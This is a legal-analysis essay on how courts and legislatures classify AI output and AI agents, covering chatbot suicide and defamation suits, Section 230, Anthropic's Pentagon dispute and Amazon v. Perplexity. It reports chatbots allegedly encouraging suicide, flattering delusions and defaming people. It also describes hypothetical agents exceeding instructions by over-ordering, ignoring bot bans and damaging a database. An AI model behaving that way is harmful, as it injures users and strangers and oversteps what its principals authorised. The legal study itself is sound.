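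If refusing protection is the mistake, a legislature can correct it for future works just as easily. Protecting earlier works is harder, because people will have copied them and built on them, but it is possible. In 1994 Congress restored copyright in many foreign works that Americans had been using freely, including Prokofiev's *Peter and the Wolf*, and the Supreme Court upheld the law in *Golan v. Holder* (2012). Orchestras had to start paying for music they had played for free, though the law gave people who had relied on free use some time to adjust. Restoring copyright also can't encourage anyone to create a work that already exists.

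Refusing protection is therefore the safer mistake for copyright, especially while there is little evidence that people need an incentive to generate images that cost almost nothing. The choice is closer for patents. An invention generally can't be patented once it has been public for long, so a later change in the law would come too late for it. A company that can't name a human inventor may also keep its discovery secret, depriving the public of the disclosure that patents are supposed to bring. On the other hand, a patent granted by mistake usually expires 20 years after the application, much sooner than a copyright.

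The human-author rule also affects software. If an AI system writes a program from prompts alone, the Copyright Office's position implies that nobody owns a copyright in the code, even though programs are literary works. Companies that rely on such code would have to protect it through secrecy and contracts, which Hersey in 1978 thought were enough.

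## AI output as speech, product or third-party content

American law has three existing categories for what a chatbot writes. A court can treat the text as speech, which the First Amendment may protect; as part of a product, whose maker is liable for defects; or as third-party content, for which Section 230 generally shields online services from liability. Trial judges have started to face this choice, mostly in lawsuits over suicides and false accusations, but appeals courts have yet to settle it.

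### One injury under three labels

Suppose a forager photographs a wild mushroom and asks a chatbot whether she can eat it. The chatbot misidentifies it as a harmless species. She eats the mushroom and spends weeks in hospital.

If a court classifies AI output as speech, the company will cite *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991). Two people had relied on *The Encyclopedia of Mushrooms* to choose wild mushrooms to eat, and both needed liver transplants. The Ninth Circuit ruled for the publisher, holding that product liability law does not apply to the ideas in a book and that a publisher has no duty to check its author's facts.

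Even so, the First Amendment does not rule out all liability for speech. People can win defamation suits, within constitutional limits. In 2019 the highest court in Massachusetts rejected a free-speech defence and upheld the manslaughter conviction of Michelle Carter, who as a teenager had pressed her boyfriend in texts and phone calls to kill himself.

If the chatbot is a product, the forager has to show a defect. In many states, this means comparing the harm a safer design would have prevented with what that design would have cost. Suppose a million people a year ask the chatbot to identify mushrooms, and twenty of them are poisoned, with losses of $100,000 each. A chatbot that refused these requests would prevent $2 million of harm. If each user values the lost convenience at 50 cents, refusal costs $500,000 in total and the original design is defective. If each user values it at $3, refusal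 costs $3 million and the original design is not defective. The court in *Winter* left room for such a claim when it remarked that software that fails to do what it was designed to do might be a product.

If the answer is third-party content, Section 230 bars the forager's lawsuit against the AI provider. She could sue only the author of the web page behind the answer, if she could find one.

A chatbot can be both speech and a product, as the Second Circuit found for the DVD program in *Corley*. The forager could then bring a product claim, and the company could raise a free-speech defence. She could also sue for ordinary negligence, which doesn't require a product.

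### Garcia v. Character Technologies

Character Technologies runs Character.AI, an app for talking to AI characters. Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida, killed himself in February 2024 after months of talking to a chatbot modelled on a figure from *Game of Thrones*. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company, its founders and Google.

Character.AI asked the court to dismiss Garcia's case. Its two main free-speech arguments, according to AEI's *Free Speech or Culpable Conduct*, were that courts had repeatedly thrown out claims that films, songs or games caused a death, and that a win for Garcia would violate the right of Character.AI's users to receive speech. George Mason University's *Interactive AI Chatbot Liability* (2026) reports that the company also argued that product liability law does not cover a service or intangible ideas.

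Judge Anne Conway let most of the claims in the Character A.I. case proceed on 21 May 2025. She wrote that she was "not prepared to hold" that the chatbot's output is speech "at this stage", because the company had not explained why words strung together by a language model would qualify. But she let the company assert its users' First Amendment rights. She also allowed the product claims to the extent that they "arise from defects in the Character A.I. app rather than ideas or expressions", a passage quoted in Reason's *AI, Free Speech, and Duty*. The alleged defects included a failure to check users' ages.

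*AI, Free Speech, and Duty* objects that Conway's own opinion calls the chatbot's output expression. The criticism of her wording is fair, but a judge can describe text as expression without deciding that the Constitution covers it.

Character Technologies had no right to an immediate appeal, so it asked Conway for permission. The Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression (FIRE), a free-speech group, supported the request in its *Proposed Amicus Brief in Support of Appeal* (2025). Conway declined in July 2025. The parties settled in January 2026, so no higher court reviewed her order, and it does not bind other judges.

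Some descriptions of the order go further than Conway did. The title of the law firm Akin Gump's *District Court Denies First Amendment Free Speech Rights for AI Chatbot* (2025) describes a denial, but Conway only postponed the question. Tech Justice Law, a group that represented Garcia, says the order established that the outputs are not protected speech because they lack human intention. Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbot Suits Open New Frontier in Debate Over Online Speech* (2025) reports that the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital-rights group, called the ruling a "punt", which is more accurate. Chief Justice Waite's remark about corporations became settled law through this kind of repetition, although his remark stated a conclusion and Conway's order left the question open.

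### Defamation suits

Two days before Conway's order, Georgia judge Tracie Cason decided a chatbot case without asking whether the output was speech. In 2023 a journalist had asked ChatGPT about a lawsuit involving the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun-rights group. ChatGPT falsely replied that the suit accused Mark Walters, a radio host, of embezzling from the foundation. Walters sued OpenAI. After Cason refused to dismiss the case, Brown and Hummel (2024) warned companies in *Judge Denies Motion to Dismiss AI Defamation Suit* that such errors might make them liable.

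Cason ruled for OpenAI in May 2025 on three ordinary grounds of defamation law. The journalist had seen ChatGPT's warnings about errors and had a copy of the real lawsuit, so a reasonable reader in his position would not have taken the answer as fact. Walters had not shown that OpenAI was negligent, or that it knew the statement was false or recklessly ignored that risk, which he had to prove as a public figure. He also conceded that he had suffered no actual loss. Cason refused to hold that releasing a model that sometimes makes mistakes is negligent in itself, because OpenAI would then be liable however careful it was.

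The outcome depended heavily on the reader. If a chatbot told an employer the same thing about a job applicant, and the employer had no court papers at hand, the employer could believe it and the applicant could suffer real harm.

In July 2026 a Delaware judge, Meghan Adams, allowed a stronger-looking defamation claim against Google to proceed. Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist, says the company's Bard chatbot falsely accused him of sexual assault and other crimes. Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026) reports that Adams saw "a new frontier for defamation law" but thought ordinary precedents were enough at this stage. Starbuck also alleges that Google deliberately biased the model against him, which he says he learned from the chatbot. Adams called that theory sensational but would not reject it before the parties had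 exchanged evidence.

Defamation law can handle AI output without a new classification because it already has rules for false statements. Some of these rules protect free speech by asking what the speaker knew or should have known. That test is hard to apply when software composes the statement, and in practice judges have applied it to the company behind the software.

### The lawsuits against OpenAI

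The largest group of injury cases is in San Francisco. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from Orange County, sued OpenAI there in August 2025, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged their son to kill himself. In their complaint, they call his death "the predictable result of deliberate design choices", according to the Daily Journal, a legal newspaper.

In February 2026 the court agreed to manage twelve such cases together, as National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026) reports. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) breaks down eight of them, of which five concern deaths and two concern minors. The group is officially titled as product liability cases, but that name is administrative and does not decide whether ChatGPT is a product.

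By late July OpenAI faced about two dozen suits, and plaintiffs' lawyers told the judge that the number could reach 50 or more (Swift, 2026, *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward*). Tech Justice Law (2026) announced three more on 16 October. No reported ruling in the coordinated cases has yet addressed whether ChatGPT's output is speech or a product.

Eric Goldman, a law professor who criticised the *Garcia* order, predicted in his blog post *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* that it would lead lawyers to bring more cases. More cases followed, though the spread of chatbots and the publicity around Raine's death would probably have produced many of them anyway. Even a non-binding order can affect the law by showing lawyers which claims survive the first hearing.

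Other courts may decide first how to classify AI output. In April 2026, federal judge Richard Seeborg refused to pause a suit by the estate of Stein-Erik Soelberg, who killed his mother, allegedly after ChatGPT fed his delusions. Courthouse News reports that OpenAI saw the suit as too similar to one already in state court. Seeborg doubted that the state case would resolve everything, so two courts are now considering overlapping facts.

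A widow says ChatGPT helped plan the 2025 shooting at Florida State University that killed her husband. OpenAI argues that it could not have known the gunman's plans and had no duty to warn anyone (Law360, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). The company also relies on the First Amendment, and the widow replies that free speech does not shield it from the suit (Law360, *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*). An appeal would go to the Eleventh Circuit, which never got to review *Garcia*. That court could rule for either side on the duty to warn without deciding the speech question.

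### Speech without a speaker

A chatbot has no constitutional rights, so anyone who says the First Amendment covers its output has to identify a person whose rights are at stake. In *Freedom of Speech and AI Output* (2023), Eugene Volokh, Mark Lemley and Peter Henderson point to the people who build the model, those who use it to write, and those who read its output.

The strongest of these arguments is based on the rights of readers. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a law that made Americans ask in writing before the post office would deliver communist propaganda from abroad. Foreign governments had no First Amendment rights to assert, so the Court relied on the rights of the people who would receive the mail. Later cases about corporate political spending also focused on the value of speech rather than on who was speaking. Corbin Barthold of TechFreedom,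 a technology think tank, shows the same concern for readers when he applies the 1959 bookseller case to AI output.

Peter Salib argues in *AI Outputs Are Not Protected Speech* (2024) that when a model generates text, nobody with First Amendment rights is communicating. In his view, the developer isn't the speaker, because the system can generate almost anything and the developer doesn't know what it will generate next. The user isn't the speaker either, because the user is asking in order to learn the answer. On this view *Lamont* is a poor precedent, because somebody abroad had written the propaganda in that case and wanted Americans to read it. The Supreme Court said in 1976 that freedom of speech "presupposes a willing speaker", and it has never decided whether readers have a right to receive text that nobody meant to communicate.

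Justice Amy Coney Barrett raised a related doubt in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), a case about state laws that limited how social media companies remove and rank posts. She agreed with the majority that a platform's selection of posts can be its own expression. But in a separate opinion she asked whether a human being would still have made an expressive choice if a company simply told an AI tool to remove "hateful" posts and left it to work out which ones those were.

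According to Tech Justice Law, Conway relied on this passage in *Garcia*, but it gives her limited support. No other justice joined Barrett's opinion, Barrett left her questions unanswered, and her example was an AI system that selects human posts, not one that writes its own text. A developer may have less control over each sentence a chatbot writes than an editor has over a newspaper, but it works hard to shape the chatbot's general character and opinions.

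Salib's argument is most convincing when nobody wants the output for its ideas, as with working code for a cyberattack. It is less convincing as a general rule, because if no AI output were covered as speech, a state could forbid chatbots to criticise its governor unless the company found some other constitutional objection. Millions of people now get explanations of politics, medicine and history from these systems, and they have much the same interest in uncensored answers as readers have in uncensored books.

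Readers' rights apply less clearly to injury suits. In *Garcia*, the company invoked its users' rights in a suit brought by the mother of a user who had died. The argument has some merit because a court order to redesign the app would affect everyone else who talks to it. But damages paid to one family restrict other users only indirectly, through the changes the company makes to avoid another lawsuit. Courts should probably be more suspicious of a law that bans discussion of a subject than of a jury's finding that a company ignored signs that a child was in danger.

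### When the design is made of words

Conway's order depends on separating the app from its output. Courts can often make that separation for social media, where autoplay, for example, works the same way whether the next video is about cooking or self-harm. According to Boies Schiller Flexner's *What the Social Media Addiction Cases Foreshadow for AI Tort Litigation*, the trial judge in the Los Angeles addiction case distinguished liability for content from liability for design, and on that basis found that *Moody* did not protect Meta.

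Some features of a chatbot are equally separate from its words. A company can check ages, alert parents, limit session length or remind users to take a break without changing the chatbot's answers. If a plaintiff shows that one of these measures would have prevented a death, a court can rule for her without deciding whether the answers are speech.

The harder claims concern how the chatbot talks. Many of the complaints object that it agreed with a user's delusions, told a teenager it loved them or discouraged someone from confiding in their family. Engineers would call each behavior a result of training, and they can reduce it by adjusting the model's weights, but users would notice only different words. A plaintiff who says "the model was too agreeable" may be asking for the same change as one who says "the model should have told my son he was wrong".

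One possible distinction is between rules about how a chatbot speaks and rules about which ideas it discusses. A duty not to claim to be human, or not to flatter every belief a user states, applies regardless of subject, so it resembles the rules on function that courts have judged under intermediate scrutiny. A duty never to discuss suicide singles out a subject, so it would risk strict scrutiny, and it would also stop a chatbot from helping someone who is grieving. Even a rule about manner is not entirely neutral, since a company may sincerely believe that a supportive tone is better for people.

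Another approach is to accept that the output is speech and ask whether it belongs to a category the state may punish. In 2014 the Minnesota Supreme Court considered the case of a nurse who had posed online as a suicidal woman and urged people to kill themselves. It struck down the state's bans on advising and encouraging suicide but upheld the ban on assisting it. A chatbot that gives a desperate user detailed instructions might count as assisting suicide, even if everything it writes is speech. However, the Minnesota statute required intent, which is hard to identify in a model and which companies rarely have.

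### Why Section 230 fits badly

Section 230 does not protect a company from claims about content it helped create. A forum displays what its users wrote, but a chatbot composes a new answer, so the company behind it seems at least partly responsible for the words. Reason magazine makes this point, and the law professor Ryan Calo told the Daily Journal that Section 230 does not apply to ChatGPT because OpenAI is itself the publisher.

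*The Pipe, Not the Posts*, by the law firm Crowell & Moring, argues the opposite, comparing generative AI to the neutral algorithms that courts have protected. It relies partly on *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), in which the Supreme Court described recommendation algorithms as passive and indifferent to content. But that case was about aiding terrorism, not Section 230, and the algorithms only distributed other people's posts.

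The case for Section 230 protection is stronger when a chatbot repeats its sources. Suppose a newspaper's website falsely reports that a builder went bankrupt. A chatbot that quotes the sentence and links to the page resembles a search engine, and under the broad reading in *Zeran*, the chatbot's operator might be protected even after the builder complains. If the website says only that the builder was late with a payment, and the chatbot turns this into bankruptcy, the false part came from the chatbot. Wolf River, a Minnesota solar company, is suing Google, alleging that an AI summary made a false claim that was not in its sources. Daily Journal's *Defamation by chatbot*, published in 2026, found that no court had explicitly extended Section 230 to generative AI output.

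Character Technologies based its motion in *Garcia* on free speech and state law rather than on Section 230 immunity for third-party content. Companies may have a tactical reason to be cautious about combining free speech and immunity defences. If a company claims that the answers express its own editorial judgment, it comes closer to being their creator, which weakens its claim to immunity. The Third Circuit used that reasoning against TikTok in 2024, in a case about its recommendations.

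Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested during a Supreme Court hearing in 2023 that Section 230 would not protect AI systems that generate new content, but a judge's remark at a hearing has no legal force. Christopher Cox and Ron Wyden, who wrote Section 230, have also said it should not cover generative AI, although their current views are not evidence of what Congress enacted in 1996.

Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced a bill in 2023 that would deny Section 230 protection for claims involving a service's use or provision of generative AI. Hawley asked the Senate to pass it without a vote that December, and Senator Ted Cruz objected. The wording was broad enough to raise questions about whether the bill would also apply to ordinary platforms that add an AI feature to users' posts. Congress has not passed the bill, but it can still settle whether Section 230 covers generative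 AI by amending the statute.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

A contract dispute has raised the question of whether building a model is itself a form of expression. Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, won a $200 million Pentagon contract in July 2025. It wanted assurances that the military would not use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, while the Pentagon insisted on access for all lawful uses. When Anthropic refused those terms in February 2026, the Pentagon designated the company a supply chain risk, which kept Claude out of the Pentagon's systems and out of contractors' work for the Pentagon.

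Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had used two separate legal powers to designate it a supply chain risk (Press Rundown, 2026, *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic*). In August, Rita Lin, a federal judge in San Francisco, found one designation illegal and called it "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). On 25 September, the D.C. Circuit upheld the other by two votes to one.

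To prove retaliation, Anthropic had to show that it engaged in protected speech, that the government took serious action against it, and that the speech caused the action. Reason's *Anthropic's "Supply Chain Risk" Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) reproduces the main passage of the D.C. Circuit's opinion. Judge Gregory Katsas accepted that the First Amendment protects Anthropic's advocacy about the safe use of AI and that the exclusion was serious, but he rejected the claim on causation. The department had hired Anthropic even though the company had campaigned for limits since its founding, so he concluded that the real reason was its refusal to sign a contract term. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented because she thought the statute did not authorise the designation, and she did not address the speech claim.

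The protected speech in that opinion is what Anthropic said about AI. The court did not decide whether Claude or the work of training it is expression. Several groups had asked for a broader answer in the San Francisco case. The Cato Institute's *Anthropic v. Department of War* calls Claude "fundamentally expressive" and describes Anthropic's design choices as protected expression. The EFF describes the dispute as an attempt to force a company to rewrite its code.

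The law professor Michael Dorf disagrees in Dorf on Law's *Is the Government Punishing Anthropic for Speech?* (2026). He compares Anthropic to a manufacturer that objects to how a customer will use its goods. The manufacturer may have good reasons and state them eloquently, but Dorf argues that its refusal to sell is not speech. He adds that Anthropic could perhaps have objected to being made to create custom expression, but that its complaint did not.

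*The First Amendment Argument Anthropic Didn't Make* (Özden, 2026) bases that argument on *303 Creative v. Elenis* (2023), in which the Supreme Court held that Colorado could not make a web designer create wedding sites for same-sex couples. Anthropic trains Claude to follow a written constitution that its employees drafted, so an order to train a different Claude might compel the company to express values it rejects. The argument is stronger against forced retraining than against a contract term that lets the military use an existing model.

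If a court accepted Özden's argument, companies could use it well outside military contracts. An AI developer that lost an injury suit might argue that an order to make its chatbot less flattering compels it to express a different view of how to treat people. After the September ruling, Anthropic said it was considering further review.

### Making AI a product by statute

In September 2025 Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced the AI LEAD Act, which would classify AI systems as products under federal law. The bill would let injured people, state attorneys general and the US Attorney General sue developers for defective design, inadequate warnings or broken promises about safety. Developers could not use their terms of service to escape liability, and states could adopt stronger rules. Congress has not passed the bill.

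Under the Act, judges would no longer have to decide whether software is too intangible to be a product. A company could still argue that a particular claim punishes speech, because Congress can't remove a constitutional defence by defining software as a product.

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive expressly defines software as a product and treats the developer of an AI system as a manufacturer. It applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. An injured person must still prove a defect, harm and a causal link between them, but not carelessness. A court can presume that a product was defective if the company withholds relevant evidence, or if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult. The harm can include medically recognised psychological injury but not damage to a reputation, so the directive would not have helped Walters.

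Even this law depends on a distinction between design and words. Under its preamble, information, such as the content of e-books and media files, is not a product. In 2021 the EU's highest court applied the older directive to an Austrian newspaper whose columnist had mistakenly told readers to leave grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours instead of minutes. A reader who followed the advice suffered a toxic reaction. The court held that the wrong advice did not make the newspaper a defective product. A lawyer for the poisoned forager would argue that a chatbot's answer is the software malfunctioning, while the company would argue that it is information, like the column. Courts will have to decide between these arguments.

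The EU can revise that answer by ordinary legislation. The European Commission would propose an amendment, and the European Parliament and the national governments would have to approve it. Usually, 15 of the 27 governments must agree, and they must represent 65% of the population. In practice, this is slow. Legislators changed what counted as a product under the previous directive, which dates from 1985, only once, in 1999, to include farm produce. But the new directive requires the Commission to evaluate it by December 2030 and every five years after that. Congress didn't require this sort of periodic review when it extended copyright to software.

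Congress could amend the AI LEAD Act with a majority in each house and the president's signature, although opponents in the Senate can usually require 60 votes. As evidence came in, Congress could narrow the definition of an AI system, cap damages or exempt small developers.

If the Supreme Court ruled that AI output is speech, only the Court or a constitutional amendment could withdraw First Amendment coverage, though Congress could pass narrower laws that might survive review. If the Court ruled that the output is not speech, legislatures could still protect it by statute, as they could have protected films after *Mutual Film*, but users would have no defence against a legislature that chose to censor it. The judge in San Francisco can postpone the question by first deciding whether each family has a valid claim under California law. If a claim fails on that ground, or succeeds because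 of a missing age check, the court does not have to decide whether ChatGPT's output is speech.

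## AI agents as tools, legal agents or persons

An AI agent acts for a person or firm, for example by browsing, buying or sending messages. When it does something its user never wanted, courts have to decide whose act it was. American law treats the agent as a tool of whoever uses it. It could instead apply the rules for employees and other human representatives, or make the AI agent a legal person responsible for its own debts.

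### One chair or a hundred

Suppose the owner of a small firm tells an AI agent to buy one office chair for $200. The agent orders 100 from an online shop, and the owner refuses to take the other 99. The shop can resell them for only $150 each, so somebody has to bear a loss of $4,950.

If the agent is a tool, the owner normally bears the loss, just as if she had typed 100 by mistake. She has a defence if the shop knew or should have known that the order was an error, but many firms buy a hundred chairs, so the shop may have had no reason to suspect one. She could try to recover the money from the agent's developer, but its terms of service probably limit what she can claim.

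If the law treats the agent like an employee, the result depends on what the shop had reason to believe. An employer must honour a deal that goes beyond the employee's instructions if the employer's own conduct made the employee appear to have authority for it. An owner who had set up a trade account for bulk orders and given the agent the password would probably have to pay, while an owner who had done nothing like that would owe for one chair at most. In the second case, the shop could claim its loss from a human employee, who had wrongly implied that he had permission and may have savings to pay with. Software has no savings, so in practice the shop would lose the $4,950.

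If the agent is a legal person and bought the chairs in its own name, it owes the money. If it has only $2,000 and no insurance, the shop collects the $2,000 and loses the remaining $2,950. But a legal person can also act as someone else's agent, as companies sometimes do, so if the AI ordered the chairs on the owner's behalf, agency law would still decide whether she was liable too.

### Electronic agents

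American courts held companies responsible for their computers' mistakes long before online shopping. In 1972, for example, a federal appeals court made the insurer State Farm honour a car policy that its computer had reinstated in error. By the 1990s, businesses' computers were ordering stock from suppliers' computers, and lawyers wondered whether two machines could make a contract when no human had agreed to the terms.

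The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act of 1999, a model law that every U.S. state except New York has adopted, allows "electronic agents" to form contracts. It defines an electronic agent as a computer program or other automated means that someone uses to start an action or respond to one without a person reviewing it. The federal E-SIGN Act of 2000 uses almost the same definition. Both laws still govern online contracts.

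The official commentary on the 1999 Act calls an electronic agent a tool and makes its user generally responsible for the results, because a tool has "no independent volition of its own". Despite the name, an electronic agent is not an agent in the sense of agency law. The drafters wrote that artificial intelligence might one day let programs act "autonomously, and not just automatically", and that courts could then reinterpret the definition, but they did not explain what the new interpretation should be.

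The statutes therefore allow the order for a hundred chairs to be a valid contract, but they leave room to dispute who must pay. Under the E-SIGN Act, a contract is not invalid merely because an electronic agent made it, so long as the agent's action is "legally attributable to the person to be bound". Other law has to determine when an action is attributable to that person.

The 1999 Act also lets an individual cancel an order after making an error with someone else's program, if the program gave no chance to correct it and the individual promptly reports the error and returns the goods. This helps a shopper who types 100 by mistake on a website with no confirmation page. It does little for the firm's owner, because her own software made the error and may have clicked through a confirmation page.

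A Singapore case shows how hard it can be to apply the law of mistake to software. In 2017 a fault on the cryptocurrency exchange Quoine led trading programs to buy one currency with another at about 250 times the market price. Quoine cancelled the trades, and B2C2, the firm that had profited, sued. In 2020 Singapore's highest court ruled for B2C2 by four votes to one. Since the programs followed fixed rules, the majority asked what B2C2's programmer had known when he wrote its software, and found that he had not expected to profit from other traders' mistakes. That approach is difficult to apply to a modern AI agent, because its developers don't write fixed rules for when it should buy something.

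### Amazon v. Perplexity

The first federal appeals court ruling on AI agents and hacking law came in August 2026, in a dispute between Amazon and the AI company Perplexity. Perplexity's web browser, Comet, runs on the user's own computer and includes an optional AI agent, the Assistant, which can shop on Amazon through the user's account. Amazon told Perplexity both before and after the launch that it did not want AI products in its store. According to SCC Online's *AI assistant or user?* (2026), the core of the dispute was Perplexity's decision not to send a "user-agent string", a short label that would have let Amazon detect when a shopper was using the Assistant and block it.

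Amazon sued in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, and a similar California statute. The federal Act punishes "whoever" intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation and obtains information from it. A victim can also sue if the conduct caused at least $5,000 of loss within a year.

Perplexity described the Assistant differently to different audiences. In a public post quoted by the trade publication Payments Dive, it defended people's right "to have an assistant or an employee acting on your behalf". In court it compared the Assistant to Apple's Safari browser, which can fill in a customer's address at checkout. The browser comparison was much safer for Perplexity, because a shop can keep out someone it has banned even if a customer sent him, but it would be odd to say that Safari needs separate permission.

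On 9 March 2026 Judge Maxine Chesney granted Amazon a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that applies until a court decides the case. She relied on *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), in which the Ninth Circuit held that a company with permission from Facebook's users also needed Facebook's permission. Search Engine Land's *Court restricts Perplexity’s AI shopping bot from accessing Amazon* reports that she told Perplexity to keep the Assistant out of password-protected accounts and delete the data it had collected. The Ninth Circuit paused the order about a week later, before it took effect, according to Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026).

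The Ninth Circuit cancelled the injunction on 4 August. Its reasoning depended on how the Assistant works. When a user asks for a product, the Assistant takes screenshots of the browser window and sends them to Perplexity's servers. The servers send back instructions on where to go next, and the browser on the user's computer requests the page from Amazon. Perplexity's servers never contact Amazon's directly. The court took the clearest account of this design from a brief by the EFF and other groups, according to *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent* (Rijo, 2026).

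Judge Milan Smith read "whoever" as referring to a person. He cited a dictionary and a definition in the federal criminal code that lists individuals, corporations and other organisations. That definition comes from the code's chapter on firearms, but the general one for federal statutes is nearly identical. He wrote that however advanced the Assistant currently is, it is "a tool, not a person for statutory ..." (quoted in McCarthy, 2026, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*).

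This reading ruled out only the Assistant as the one that accessed Amazon's computers. Perplexity could still have done so because it is a corporation. Smith applied a 2021 Supreme Court decision in which "access" meant entering a computer system or part of one. Perplexity received screenshots and sent instructions, but on the evidence so far only the user had entered Amazon's system. *Power Ventures* did not settle the matter because the court in that case had assumed that the company accessed Facebook.

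Smith also relied on the rule of lenity, under which courts resolve real ambiguity in a criminal statute in the defendant's favour. If Perplexity was breaking the law, its customers might be guilty of conspiring with or helping it, and he doubted that Congress meant to make criminals of people who use an AI shopping assistant. The California claim failed for similar reasons. The state's statute defines access more broadly, but liability still depends on which person accessed the computer or caused the access.

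The court limited its ruling. "We do not establish a new legal regime governing agentic AI," Smith wrote. He left open whether Perplexity might be liable in tort, the law of civil wrongs such as negligence, and whether different evidence might show that Perplexity controls the Assistant closely enough to count as entering Amazon's servers itself. The court added in a footnote that Amazon could still regulate access through its terms of service. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) notes that, because the appeal concerned a temporary order, the court decided only that Amazon was unlikely to win.

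Amazon asked the court to reconsider (MediaPost, *Amazon Presses Perplexity Shopping Agent Ban*, 2026). The court refused on 10 September (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026).

The law firm ZwillGen treats the Assistant's status as one of the court's two key findings. But Amazon had accused Perplexity, not the software, of entering its computers, so Smith could have reached the same result without saying what the Assistant is. A later court might therefore treat that description as dictum. The description is also easy to quote without the qualifiers "currently" and "for statutory purposes", and the 1886 remark about corporations shows how influential a short statement can become.

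### What the ruling leaves open

Amazon soon changed its approach. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in September Amazon blocked Muse, Meta's AI assistant, with a notice that unauthorised agents violate the conditions shoppers had accepted. On 21 September, Amazon filed an amended complaint accusing Perplexity of telling the Ninth Circuit something inconsistent with what its own servers did. The August ruling relies on an account of what those servers do, so a significant error in that account could revive the hacking claims.

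Contract claims can be effective. In 2022, the Ninth Circuit ruled that hiQ probably did not violate the federal hacking law by collecting public data from LinkedIn. The law firm Ropes & Gray notes that hiQ still ended up with a $500,000 judgment and a permanent ban because it had broken LinkedIn's user agreement. But the most obvious people for Amazon to sue are the customers who accepted its conditions, and few retailers want to sue their customers. In comments published with McCarthy's article, the law professor Eric Goldman warns that website owners could use such terms to make ordinary online activity legally risky.

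The ruling's reliance on where the software runs may not last. Many agents now run on their developers' servers, and OpenAI's ChatGPT agent has used its own virtual computer since 2025. A company could avoid liability by sending the same clicks through the customer's laptop, even though neither the customer nor the shop would notice a difference.

In *Agentic AI Deserves a Presumption of Authorization*, Wu (2026) proposes that courts ask whose task the agent was carrying out. He draws on agency law, under which an employer is generally not liable for what an employee does purely for his own purposes, which an English judge in 1834 called "a frolic of his own". Under this test, a developer would share the user's right to enter a website while its agent carried out the user's task. The developer would lose that right if it used the visit for its own purposes, such as collecting prices to sell.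 Wu applies the test to the developer rather than to the software because the Restatement of Agency, an influential summary of American law, treats programs as instruments of the people who use them.

Wu's test is better than one based on the location of a server, and it would give companies less reason to redesign their products around a legal rule. It works less well when an agent simply makes a mistake. The agent that ordered a hundred chairs was neither serving its developer's interests nor doing what the owner asked. Wu's answer on access would not settle who should pay for the chairs.

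When an agent chooses its own steps, it may also be unclear whether anyone intended an unlawful one. Suppose the firm's owner tells an agent to keep the office supplied. It finds a supplier she has never heard of, ignores a notice that bars automated visitors, and opens an account. She can hardly have intended to access a website she did not know existed. The agent can't be guilty, because it is not a person. Its developer's computers may have entered the site, but nobody at the company chose the site. A court might find a general intention in the owner's instruction or the developer's design, or it might conclude that nobody broke the law.

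The EFF observed that an AI system's intent was irrelevant to the August ruling because the Assistant was a tool that users operated. Courts will find intent harder to avoid as users give less specific instructions. Law professors Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin argued in 2024 that the law should stop looking for intentions in AI agents and hold the people and companies that use them to objective standards, such as reasonable care.

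### When an agent harms a stranger

Classifying an AI agent as a tool helps a shop collect payment from the agent's owner, but it can hurt someone who never agreed to deal with the agent. Suppose an agent damages a supplier's database while comparing prices, and repairs cost $50,000. If a human employee had carelessly done the same thing on the job, the employer would have to pay even if she had trained and supervised him well. If the agent is a tool, its owner usually has to pay only if she was careless herself, for example by ignoring a warning. Otherwise the supplier has to prove that the developer was careless or that its product was defective, and product liability often excludes purely financial losses.

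A court could apply the rule on employers' liability for their employees to AI agents by analogy. But under that rule an employer is liable only if the employee did something wrong, so the court would first need a standard of careful behaviour for software. It could compare the agent with a competent human doing the same job. That would be fairly easy if the agent had wiped a database, but harder for tasks that no human could do at the same speed or scale.

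Congress could also write a new rule. Transformer, a publication on AI policy, reported in *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) that the SAFE AI Act would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. The proposal is a discussion draft with one Republican backer. Under such a rule, the supplier could sue the developer, who can probably pay and is well placed to prevent the same error in every copy of the model. It is less clear whether an unwanted order for chairs would count as an action against a third party.

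The objection to this approach is that users also affect how safe an agent is. The user decides how much money it can spend and whether it must ask before acting. If the developer always pays for the harm, the user has less reason to set sensible limits. A company that releases a model for anyone to download may have no way to impose those limits itself. A rule that let the developer recover part of the cost from a careless user would reduce this problem.

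### State bans on personhood

Several states have decided in advance that an AI system can't be a legal person.

| State | Measure | Effect | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idaho | House Bill 720 | Forbids granting personhood to AI, environmental elements, nonhuman animals and inanimate objects | Law since 2022 |
| North Dakota | House Bill 1361 | Excludes AI, environmental elements, animals and inanimate objects from the legal definition of "person" | Law since 2023 |
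| Utah | House Bill 249 | Bars government bodies from granting or recognising legal personhood in AI, and also in bodies of water, land, plants, animals, weather and astronomical objects | Law since 2024 |
| Ohio | House Bill 469 | Would declare AI systems "nonsentient" and bar them from personhood, marriage, owning property and managing companies | Introduced in 2025 |

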